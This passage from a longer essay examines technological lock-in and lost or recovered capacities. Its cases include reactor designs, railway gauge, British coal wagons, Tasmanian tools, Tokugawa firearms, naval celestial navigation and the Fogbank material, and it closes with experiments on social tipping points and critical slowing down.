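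Light water may have beaten its rivals because it was the better technology, or it may have been better only because engineers had more practice with it. According to Puffert's summary, Cowan sees scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have proved superior with equal development. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further, stating that light water blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. This history cannot establish that claim, because those designs never received equal development.

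By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, this looks like a second-degree case, since buyers had no reliable way to identify a better reactor. However, they treat a later model of Cowan's as third-degree. In that model, each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. Buyers acting separately ignore the value of this information to others, so a central planner would test more designs than they do before settling on one. If that is right, the attainable alternative in the 1960s was to continue developing several designs for longer, even though nobody could tell which was best. Switching has become more expensive each year since then, as the industry has gained experience with the adopted design and neglected the others, but the case does not show that engineers would be unable to develop another design if someone paid for it.

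### Railway gauge

Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart. Puffert traces this width, or gauge, to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle in England. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with these carts and kept their gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. A rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. None of the original equipment is still in use, but the gauge remains because each new part has to fit the old ones, and railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once.

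Many engineers would prefer a broader gauge today but do not think the benefit would justify the cost of conversion. Differences in gauge between neighbouring lines have been a bigger problem, because goods and passengers have to change trains. North America had six common gauges by the 1870s. Railway builders there mostly wanted to serve local traffic and did not foresee a continental network, so this too was an unforeseeable mistake, or second-degree in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms.

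People were also able to correct the mismatch in railway gauges. Most railways in the American South had rails 5 feet apart. In 1886 they moved them to a width that northern trains could use, all over a single Memorial Day weekend, according to Churbuck's *Path dependence* (2005). An invented example shows why they had to move together. Suppose nine southern lines all connect with one another, and each also connects with four northern lines. Each connection with a matching gauge is worth 1 to a railway, and conversion costs 2. A southern line that stays as it is gets 8. If it converts alone, it gets only 2, because it gains four connections, loses eight and pays for the work. If all nine convert, each gets 10, but no line wants to go first.

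They do not all need to agree in advance. Once four of a line's eight southern neighbours have converted, the line gets 6 by converting and 4 by staying, so the remaining lines will convert without persuasion. The feedback that holds a standard in place can therefore also spread its replacement, if enough users switch at once. Puffert attributes the quick standardisation in North America to growing demand for long-distance transport, the formation of large railway systems and cooperation among independent companies.

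Coordination does not always make conversion affordable. Spain kept its own gauge because changing it would have cost an estimated $5 billion, and Australia still has three regional gauges. Wherever railways have settled on a common gauge, it has been one of the earliest ones. The southern railways became compatible by joining an existing majority. No significant region has moved to a new gauge simply because engineers thought it better.

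Puffert's strongest example of waste is the small coal wagon that British railways used until after the Second World War. He cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The savings would also have come only after the railways had replaced a large share of the wagons. The small wagons disappeared after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

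This case comes closest to meeting Liebowitz and Margolis's demand, because a better wagon existed and later proved attainable. Puffert notes, however, that Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the law and the ownership earlier. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from them. The exact loss is uncertain, but the obstacle was mostly legal and organisational, and a political decision removed it.

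### Momentum, control and carbon

Three broader theories apply similar reasoning to whole systems of machines, firms and laws. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of large systems to become harder to redirect as they grow. Society has considerable control over a young technology. Once companies, careers, training and regulations depend on it, the technology influences society more than society influences it. In a 1969 study of the German chemical industry, Hughes described how firms that had built up staff and equipment for high-pressure chemistry looked for other ways to use them, including making synthetic petrol.

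Hughes's theory of technological momentum predicts that systems become steadily harder to redirect, with no threshold beyond which change is impossible. In the metaphor, a heavier object needs a stronger push, but no object is too heavy to move. The theory also suggests that careers and regulations have to change along with the machines, since new machines alone leave them in place, and this fits the case of the British coal wagons well.

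David Collingridge's dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that by the time people know a technology's effects, changing it has become slow and expensive. He therefore recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct if the choice proves wrong.

This claim is also about cost, but it leads to a point of no return if changing course becomes unaffordable before people discover the harm. Suppose the cost of changing course starts at 1 and doubles every five years, and people can pay at most 4. They can then act only in the first ten years, so if the harm becomes clear in year 12, they discover it too late. If the cost doubles every eight years instead, they can afford to act until year 16, which gives them four years after discovering the harm. They could gain time by learning faster, slowing adoption or saving more for the change. The electricity companies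 that ordered reactors before they knew the cost did the opposite.

Gregory Unruh applied the idea of lock-in to fossil fuels. In his account of "carbon lock-in", power stations, roads, fuel suppliers, regulators and everyday habits developed together, and each gives people a reason to keep the others. Governments encourage the system's growth because people depend on it, and that growth makes people more dependent. Low-carbon alternatives may therefore spread slowly even when they are affordable.

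Unruh also predicts that the cost of exit will rise, but he called his 1999 thesis *Escaping Carbon Lock-In*, so he thought exit was possible. The cost can also fall, and cheaper solar panels have already reduced it. The energy system has no point of no return, but its lock-in may last long enough for the climate to pass one. For example, an ice sheet could pass its threshold while countries are slowly replacing their power stations, and the ice may then be lost even if they complete the replacement.

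### Tools and human capacities

In most of these cases, people can still do the work, but lock-in limits their choice of tools. A typist can write any sentence on either keyboard, and a railway with an inconvenient gauge can still carry freight. People who can't easily change their tools have lost some agency, because they can't act on a preference, but they would lose much more if they couldn't type or run a railway.

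The cases are better evidence about collective agency. David describes typewriter buyers as "free to choose" yet constrained by events they had forgotten. Each southern railway could have changed its gauge before 1886, but changing alone would have been foolish. A group may therefore be unable to reach a result that all its members want and are each free to work towards. The remedy is some means of acting together, such as the railways' agreement or Britain's nationalisation. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' warning about losing influence over the state and the economy together, since removing the coal wagons required state action.

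Cases such as QWERTY and railway gauge can't show how common lock-in is, because historians study them for having lasted and pay less attention to early leaders that soon disappeared. Paul David wrote that the keyboard's story does not establish how much of the world works this way.

Lock-in among technical standards may make escape look easier than it would be after a loss of skill. In Arthur's model, the losing technology stays as good as it was. If A leads by 20 adopters and nobody adopts anything for ten years, a person who prefers B still needs a payment of only 2 to choose it. Suppose instead that B is work done by people, and that its payoff falls by 0.5 a year as they forget how to do it. After ten years the payment has to be 7, though A has gained no new adopters. Delay alone makes it harder to return to B, unlike a keyboard layout, which anyone can still look up.

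Escaping lock-in also requires skilled people. The southern railways could convert their tracks in a weekend because they had engineers and track workers who knew how to move a rail. Agreement alone would not have been enough, just as a society that had given up farming could not return to it by unanimous vote if nobody remembered how to grow food.

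## Societies that lost or recovered a capacity

The world's population could not return to foraging even if everyone remembered how, because farming supports far more people than wild food could feed. Some societies have lost a capacity because too few people practised it, and others have given one up and later wanted it back. The five cases below range from prehistoric Tasmania to the American nuclear weapons programme, and researchers disagree about most of them.

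### Farming and the way back to foraging

People began to cultivate cereals about 12,000 years ago. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) estimates that cultivation produced 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and foraging 1,662, so farmers got about 63% as much food per hour. Allowing for bad harvests and the long wait for a crop lowers this to 58 or 59%. The estimates use data on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools, and they include the work of processing grain and of growing what farmers kept for seed or lost in storage. The results do not support the common explanation that people took up farming because it was an easier way to get food.

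These estimates are rough because they come from few societies and the returns to foraging vary widely. But most known biases favour farming. Recent farmers use metal tools and grow cereals improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers often live on land that farmers did not want. The first farmers therefore probably did no better per hour than foragers, and may have done considerably worse.

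A foraging family could still gain by planting a little, because it would give up only its least rewarding foraging. This explains gardens better than full dependence on crops. As a family farms more, it keeps collecting only the best wild foods, which it has less and less reason to give up. Bowles therefore proposes that population growth explains the rest. Farming produces more food from the same land, and people who move less can raise children more easily. Farming groups grew, and may have used their numbers and weapons to take over foragers' land. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found signs of this growth in cemeteries, where the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 rises after farming arrives, which indicates a higher birth rate.

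Population growth can gradually prevent a society from returning to foraging, as an invented example shows. Suppose the wild food in a valley can feed 500 people, and all 500 take up farming. If their numbers then grow by 0.1% a year, there are about 553 of them after a century, and a return to foraging would leave roughly a tenth without food. After 700 years there are just over 1,000, and a return would leave half without food. The number of people who would have to leave or starve rises until nobody would consider returning, but there is no particular year in which return becomes impossible. Butler's fictional treatise made the same argument about machines.

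A farming society can lose the ability to return to foraging even though any single farmer can still do it, and even if nobody has forgotten how. Teaching everybody to hunt and gather would not restore that ability, but a fall in population might.

Britain may have lost cereal farming and later recovered it. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) argue from radiocarbon dates on crops and wild plants that cereals arrived in about 4000 BC but did not last. Between about 3300 and 1500 BC the population was smaller and lived largely by keeping animals. Cereals returned on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. Stevens and Fuller think the climate started the decline, though it is hard to tell whether people gave up crops because the population had fallen, or the population fell because people gave up crops.

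Bishop's *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* tests this claim against plant remains from Scotland and disputes that one account fits the whole of Britain. If some communities kept growing cereals throughout, Britain as a whole never lost the skill, and Bronze Age farmers may have had neighbours to learn from. Even on Stevens and Fuller's account, people moved from one kind of farming to another. The British case shows that people can stop depending on a particular crop when they have animals to live on, which is a much smaller change than returning to foraging.

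### Tasmania and the number of learners

A small population may have too few people to keep a difficult skill alive. Henrich (2004) makes this argument about Tasmania in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. People reached Tasmania by land about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears.

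Some of these tools may never have existed in Tasmania, but the clearest losses were gradual. Rocky Cape had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to sew warm clothing. Fish bones also disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, though one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals.

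In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person among them. Most copies are worse than the original. The commonest result falls short by an amount a, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The copies also vary by an amount b, so now and then somebody does better than the person they copied. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by:

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

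The term b ln N is the expected gap between the best person and the average one. It grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. The 0.577 is there because the copies are lopsided, with lucky ones further above the commonest result than unlucky ones are below it. Skill holds steady when the whole expression is zero, which gives a critical number of learners:

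N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

This is about 616 when a/b is 7 and about 4,550 when a/b is 9. The table shows the change in skill per generation, in units of b.

| Learners N | Easier skill (a/b = 7) | Harder skill (a/b = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |

There were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without older people. A group of that size keeps improving at skills with an a/b below about 7.3 and loses those above about 7.5. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became finer while bone tools became cruder and then vanished. (Henrich describes 4,000 learners as slowly improving at the harder skill, but by the formula they slowly lose it.)

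The model has a threshold but no sudden change. When N falls below the critical number, the skill goes from slowly improving to slowly declining. People would hardly notice the difference within a lifetime, but over many generations it determines whether the skill survives.

A group can regain a lost skill in the model, though recovery can take longer than the decline. Suppose 1,000 learners practise the harder skill for 100 generations. Their average skill falls by about 151b. If the group then grows to 10,000, it needs about 190 generations to regain its original average. But if one outsider with the full skill joins, everyone copies that person, and the next generation's average is only about 8b below the outsider's level. Contact with people who have kept a skill can therefore restore it far faster than population growth can. Without continued contact, a group of 1,000 would start to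 lose the skill again.

Several archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Grease and ochre may have protected them from the cold better than clothing did, and hunting seals may have been a better use of time than fishing. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate and also hunted seals, used bows, nets, barbed spears, bone tools and sewn clothing. His comparison is good evidence against the claim that such tools are useless in a cold maritime climate, but it doesn't rule out local reasons for dropping one or two of them.

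In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), a reply to Henrich, the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanian technology was adequate for the way people lived, and that the complexity of foragers' tools depends more on their environment and risk of going hungry than on their population size. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that Henrich's model and others like it link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and living societies.

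Henrich's model assumes that every learner can find and copy the best person on an island four-fifths the size of Ireland, which is an obvious weakness. Henrich shows that if people learn from their parents part of the time, skill changes more slowly but the critical number stays the same. But this calculation assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If people learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference. Some studies of small societies attribute 70 to 80% of craft learning to parents, although Henrich doubts their methods.

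More basically, nobody has measured a or b for any Tasmanian skill. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the critical number by 2.7, so a modest error in the ratio can turn a predicted loss into a predicted gain. Henrich's model explains how isolation could destroy a skill that people still wanted, but it is still unclear whether this happened in Tasmania. If the Tasmanians had stopped wanting bone tools, they lost no agency when the tools disappeared.

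### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

In the best-known story of a society giving up a technology, the main cause is government policy rather than isolation or population. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and armies used them in large numbers in the civil wars of the following decades. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then returned to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868.

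By Perrin's account, Japan's government curbed the use of guns over several decades without banning them outright. From 1607 it concentrated gunmaking in one town and required smiths to get permission for each order. It then approved few orders except its own. Perrin thought the policy succeeded partly because the samurai were numerous and disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. It also helped that Japan was hard to invade, so its rulers had little need for better weapons.

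Later research has undermined the idea that guns disappeared. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside full of them. Farmers used guns to drive wild boar and deer away from their crops. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and schools continued to teach gunnery. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion, which ended in 1638. Japan then had no major war for over two centuries, which would account for much of the decline in military use even without Perrin's explanation.

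Progress in gunmaking did largely stop. When an American squadron arrived in 1853, many Japanese guns were still matchlocks, a design that European armies had replaced around 1700. Japan returned to modern firearms quickly because its rulers could buy rifles abroad and had smiths and gunners at home. By the civil war of 1868 and 1869, both sides were using imported rifles.

Japan's case therefore suggests that a government can hold a technology back while it controls production and faces no armed rival. It is poor evidence that a society can renounce a technology so thoroughly that it loses the means to return to it. The policy did not last once foreign warships posed an armed threat. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put similar pressure on any country that limits AI.

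### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

The US Navy gave up celestial navigation for a more ordinary reason: a machine did the job better. A navigator can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles by using a sextant to measure the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon. By 1995, the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) could give the position to within feet. The US Naval Academy cut its full course on celestial navigation in 1998 after consulting ship commanders, to the relief of midshipmen who had had to work through volumes of tables, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015).

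The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in stages. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's officer training programme at universities dropped the subject in 2000 and the Academy dropped it in 2006. The Navy also ended training in the fleet in 2006. It lost the skill more slowly than it ended the lessons, because officers who had already learned celestial navigation could still use it, but the number who had never learned it grew each year.

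The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation because it worried that cyberattacks or failures could disable electronic navigation. It restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011. On instructions from the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, the Navy later required new officers to learn the subject, and the Naval Academy began teaching it again in 2015. The Academy still had its sextants, and a standard textbook was available. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, shared its materials.

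The return was modest at first. The Academy's students got three hours of theory, and the magazine Ocean Navigator found that only those who sailed on the training yacht learned to use a sextant. The Navy's school for surface officers in Newport offered 26 hours, including sextant practice. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a shorter gap at the Coast Guard Academy, which dropped the subject in 2005 and restored it within a few years.

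Hours of teaching are only a rough guide to how many officers could find their position if GPS failed. After three hours of slides, a student may know that the method exists and where to look it up, but be unable to use it in an emergency. That knowledge may be enough if the Navy has months to prepare and experienced people to teach the rest.

The Navy could not count on such people indefinitely. In the early 1980s a retired captain, Terry Carraway, founded an organisation to keep in touch with people who could teach celestial navigation in a national emergency. It had more than 500 members at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway said, the old navigators had died.

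### Nuclear weapons design and Fogbank

Unlike navigators, nuclear weapons designers have not had centuries to write down what a beginner needs to know, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains, the two sociologists distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. People acquire tacit knowledge mainly by working with those who have it.

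The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, illustrates the difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

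MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stops and no new generation learns from the old, nuclear weapons will have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A state could build them again, but it would have to reinvent part of the process. Supporters of disarmament would welcome this loss, and for them a point of no return would be a goal. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats nuclear weapons as the product of a large socio-technical system and argues that lasting disarmament means taking that system apart, including its materials, institutions and tacit knowledge.

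The United States unintentionally lost much of its ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in its submarine-launched W76 warhead. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to renew the W76 and needed more. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

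The agency recognised the risk and planned to build a new facility early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute. But it opened the facility about a year late, interrupted work at the pilot plant to pay for other programmes, and put off the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 the final test batches had problems. The agency made Fogbank a priority for all its laboratories and factories and still missed its deadline. It completed the first renewed warhead in September 2008, a year late.

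The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on a Los Alamos article to explain what went wrong when engineers tried to remake Fogbank. They reconstructed the process from old records, but their modern version removed too much of an impurity that the warhead needed. The original method had happened to leave in the right amount. The first makers apparently never recorded the impurity's importance because they did not know about it, so even a complete set of their notes might not have helped.

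This goes further than the usual idea of tacit knowledge. An experienced worker could have shown a newcomer how to do the job, but perhaps could not have explained why a cleaner method would fail. The new team had to find that out by experiment, and ended up understanding the material better than its predecessors had.

The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready. This was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the agency then expected to spend on renewing the W76. Lost knowledge was not the only cause. GAO points out that the facility opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead, so better management might have avoided much of the trouble.

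Some officials and experts had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the country should design new warheads rather than keep renewing old ones. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, counters that the recovery shows existing programmes are enough. The recovery counts against the case for new warheads, but one success with one material is weak evidence that existing programmes are enough.

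The Fogbank case is also a mild test of uninvention, because the United States still had warheads to examine, some records, a pilot plant, and laboratories full of weapons scientists. A country that had disbanded all of these would face a much harder task, but it might not need to reproduce the old design exactly. Much of the difficulty with Fogbank came from having to match the original material. The Navy preferred it to a substitute because it had worked in nuclear tests, and the agency had to certify its work without new ones.

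### What made recovery possible

Recovery was easiest where some people still practised the skill. The US Navy could borrow teaching materials from instructors who had never stopped teaching it, and Japanese rulers could call on working smiths and gunners. In Tasmania, by contrast, rising seas had cut learners off from everyone who might have retaught them. The mainland was only about 200 kilometres away, but in Henrich's model that is enough to isolate a population.

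Written records are a less reliable substitute. The Navy's textbooks worked well because generations of teachers had tested them on beginners and corrected whatever was confusing. Nobody had done this with the records for Fogbank. The agency's review of an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong, and recommended trying out processes early and often. An organisation that wants to be able to recover a lost capacity should therefore have newcomers periodically do the work from its records, since they will soon discover what is missing.

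An authority can order people to resume a practice, but the order doesn't restore lost knowledge. The Chief of Naval Operations could reinstate training in celestial navigation because there were people to teach it. The nuclear agency had just as much power over its laboratories, but its top-priority effort in 2007 still missed the deadline. In the farming example, people would easily understand an order to return to foraging but would be unable to obey it.

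When a farming population has grown larger than foraging could feed, a failed attempt to return to foraging would leave people hungry. The navy that brought back the sextant and the plant that changed how it made a material did not face this risk, so they could make mistakes and try again. A return to foraging has to be gradual enough for the population to fall or for people to find another source of food, as the Britons who turned to herding may have done.

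The slow losses among these cases were harder to reverse than the fast ones, but this may depend less on speed than on whether people with the knowledge remain. Farming populations grew for many generations, and Tasmanian bone tools declined over thousands of years, so nobody who remembered the earlier way of life was still alive at the end. The Navy's gap in celestial navigation lasted about a decade, and the skill still had practitioners in several services, on merchant ships and on private yachts. Production of Fogbank had stopped for only 11 years when the agency needed it again, but the knowledge of how to make it had depended on the staff of a single plant, and almost everyone who understood it had gone.

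## Experiments on tipping points and their warning signs

Researchers can look for a threshold directly by giving many laboratory groups the same choice and changing one thing at a time. They can't do this with a historical case like Tasmania, where testing whether the bone tools would have survived with twice as many toolmakers would mean rerunning history.

Many of these experiments draw on a thought experiment in sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A hundred people stand in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a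 threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows. Although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both cases, newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first and a lone troublemaker in the second.

Making the same replacement after all 100 have joined would not stop the riot, because each of them then sees 99 other rioters, which is enough to keep everybody rioting.

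Perfectly even spacing is unrealistic, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. The average threshold stays the same, so a survey of average attitudes would not detect the difference between a crowd just below that point and one just above it.

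Real people are less consistent than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time. Without these errors, about a quarter of the crowds with the critical spread of thresholds rioted almost completely and the rest stalled. With the errors, almost every crowd of 100 was rioting within 25 rounds, because wherever a gap in the thresholds stopped the riot from spreading, someone eventually joined by mistake. Groups of ten remained hard to predict, so one person's threshold is more likely to decide the outcome in a small committee than in a large institution.

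### Committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a threshold among real people. They recruited 194 participants online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, and both typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants could not see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were told to use the same alternative name in every round.

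In the five groups where the committed minority was less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where the minority made up 25 to 31%, between 72 and 100% adopted it. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in this game probably lies near or between those figures. Centola and colleagues do not expect it to be the same elsewhere. In their model, the threshold is higher when people take more past meetings into account. Players also had only a financial reason to keep the old name, whereas people are often attached to real customs.

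People in the majority adopted the new name only to match their next partner, without anyone persuading them that it was better. Centola and colleagues point out that governments and organisations could exploit this by placing committed participants in online communities.

Groups of AI systems can tip too, but the share of committed agents needed varies widely. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had copies of a language model play a similar game, usually in populations of 24. Each agent had to choose the same letter as its partner and could see only its own last few rounds. Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added committed agents, which always used another letter. The share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2%, or about one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter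 was already in use. One model abandoned its less favoured letter without any committed agents.

These preferences appeared only in groups. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but populations leaned towards M. Agents' reactions to early matches and mismatches slightly favoured one letter, and repeated meetings amplified the difference. Testing one agent alone would therefore not have revealed which convention a population would adopt or how stable it would be.

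Critics suggested that the models might just be repeating material about such games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this criticism overlooks the group-level preferences and tipping points. The tipping points also varied widely, which counts against the critics' explanation, since a model copying the published human result would presumably have tipped near 25%. But the four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about later ones.

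### Norms that most people no longer want

Neither name is better in the naming game, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose convention became worse for them over time. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, as everyone knew, the students' payoffs switched one by one to favour green, until nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole group had changed.

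Students who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger if more of the group had chosen the other colour. Let b be the extra reward for green, p the maximum penalty and q the share of the group choosing green. On average, choosing green then costs p(1 − 2q) more in penalties than choosing blue. Green pays better once b is larger than that, which gives a tipping threshold of:

q = 0.5 − 0.5b/p

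The threshold is 43% if b is 14% of p, and 30% if b is 40% of p. Some people may switch earlier because they expect others to follow, but Andreoni and colleagues predicted that there would be enough of them to reach the threshold only if it was below about 35%. They ran six groups in each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Groups that abandoned blue |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Threshold of 30%, through a larger reward for green | 6 of 6 |
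| Threshold of 23%, through a smaller penalty | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 1 of 6 |
| 43%, with faster news of others' choices | 1 of 6 |
| 43%, with smaller groups | 3 of 6 |
| 43%, with a prize for early movers | 3 of 6 |
| 43%, with information on what most people prefer | 4 of 6 |
| 43%, with a poll | 5 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. A later VoxEU column by the same researchers, *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, reports ten successes rather than nine in the last two conditions combined. It also reports that, with a threshold of 43%, the share choosing green never exceeded 20%, even when nearly everyone preferred it. With only six groups per condition, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

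Most groups that could set their own penalties set them high, which made change harder. Members who still preferred blue chose high penalties, and so did many who preferred green, because they wanted to avoid the losses of a messy transition. People were especially likely to raise the penalty after large losses of their own. Faster information about other people's choices didn't help either, because those who tried to start a change quickly saw that they were alone. Even in groups that changed, most of those who moved first ended up with less money than if everyone had always chosen blue.

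These students had lost collective agency while keeping their individual freedom, much like the southern railway companies before 1886. The poll usually restored their collective agency, though it changed nobody's payoff. It gave them reason to expect that others would act with them.

An abstract from the University of Lausanne describes an experiment in which differences among participants sometimes greatly limited the effect of small interventions meant to tip the group. Where these interventions succeeded, average welfare was lower than in a comparable treatment where tipping was ineffective.

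### Hit songs and better platforms

An experiment with pop songs shows that chance can decide an outcome without any threshold. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people and could also see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

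When people could see download counts, the popular songs became more popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would be popular. Both effects were stronger in a second run, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. Duncan Watts later wrote that "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 in quality, but first in popularity in one world and 40th in another.

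This is good evidence for path dependence, because the eight worlds differed only by chance. It is weaker evidence for lock-in, because people took part only once, so they could not come to regret a choice and switch, and nothing stopped anyone from downloading an unpopular song.

Hossain and Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009) tested lock-in more directly by giving an inferior platform a head start. Participants never got stuck on it in 60 contests, according to the researchers' own summary in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). This seems to contradict both the theory of lock-in and the experiments on norms.

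The details of the game explain much of the difference. Each market had two people of one type and two of another, such as buyers and sellers. They did best on a platform with more people of the other type and fewer of their own. In one version, each person earned 9 if all four used platform A and 7 if all four used platform B. Everyone had to use B for the first five rounds and could choose freely in every round after that.

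A person who left B alone would earn only 1. But if one person of each type left together, both would still earn 7, while the two who stayed would drop to 5. Two people could therefore try the better platform without earning less, and if the other two followed, everyone would earn 9. In a group of 20 with a threshold of 43%, nine people have to move before moving benefits them. Two out of four is a larger share, but each person needs only one other to move with them.

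Bozzo (2009) objected that the game's result was unsurprising because the game lacks increasing returns of the kind Paul David described for QWERTY. New typists joined the market and spent years learning to type, but the game has no new users and nobody in it spends years learning to use a platform.

The result is also fragile. In *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), markets with the original payoffs again moved to the better platform, which kept more than 80% of users after the first few free rounds. Heggedal and Helland then raised a single payoff from 8 to 19. A person earned it by staying on B when the other person of their type left and both people of the other type stayed. This made staying behind during a transition more rewarding, but did not change what anyone earned when all four people were on the same platform. The better platform's share fell below 30%,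 although standard theory predicts no such effect. Heggedal and Helland attribute the drop to people repeating whatever had paid well before.

Together, these experiments suggest that lock-in depends on how many people must move together, what the first movers lose, and whether people can see that another arrangement is better. In the platform game, a pair could move for free and the payoffs were known. In the norm game, first movers lost money, so groups stayed with a choice they knew was worse. In the song market, people could not easily tell which songs were best and used popularity as a guide. In the naming game, neither name was better, so tipping there does not show whether groups find the best option.

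### Slower recovery near a threshold

In many systems, the forces that restore the stable state weaken as a threshold approaches, so the system takes longer to recover from small shocks. This slower recovery, called critical slowing down, can be a warning sign that the system is close to tipping.

The earlier equation for an office's reliance x on its program under pressure r, dx/dt = r + x − x³, shows why. If a busy week pushes x slightly away from a stable state x*, the difference shrinks at a rate of 3x*² − 1. This rate is 2 when x* is −1 and falls to zero at the threshold, where x* is −0.577.

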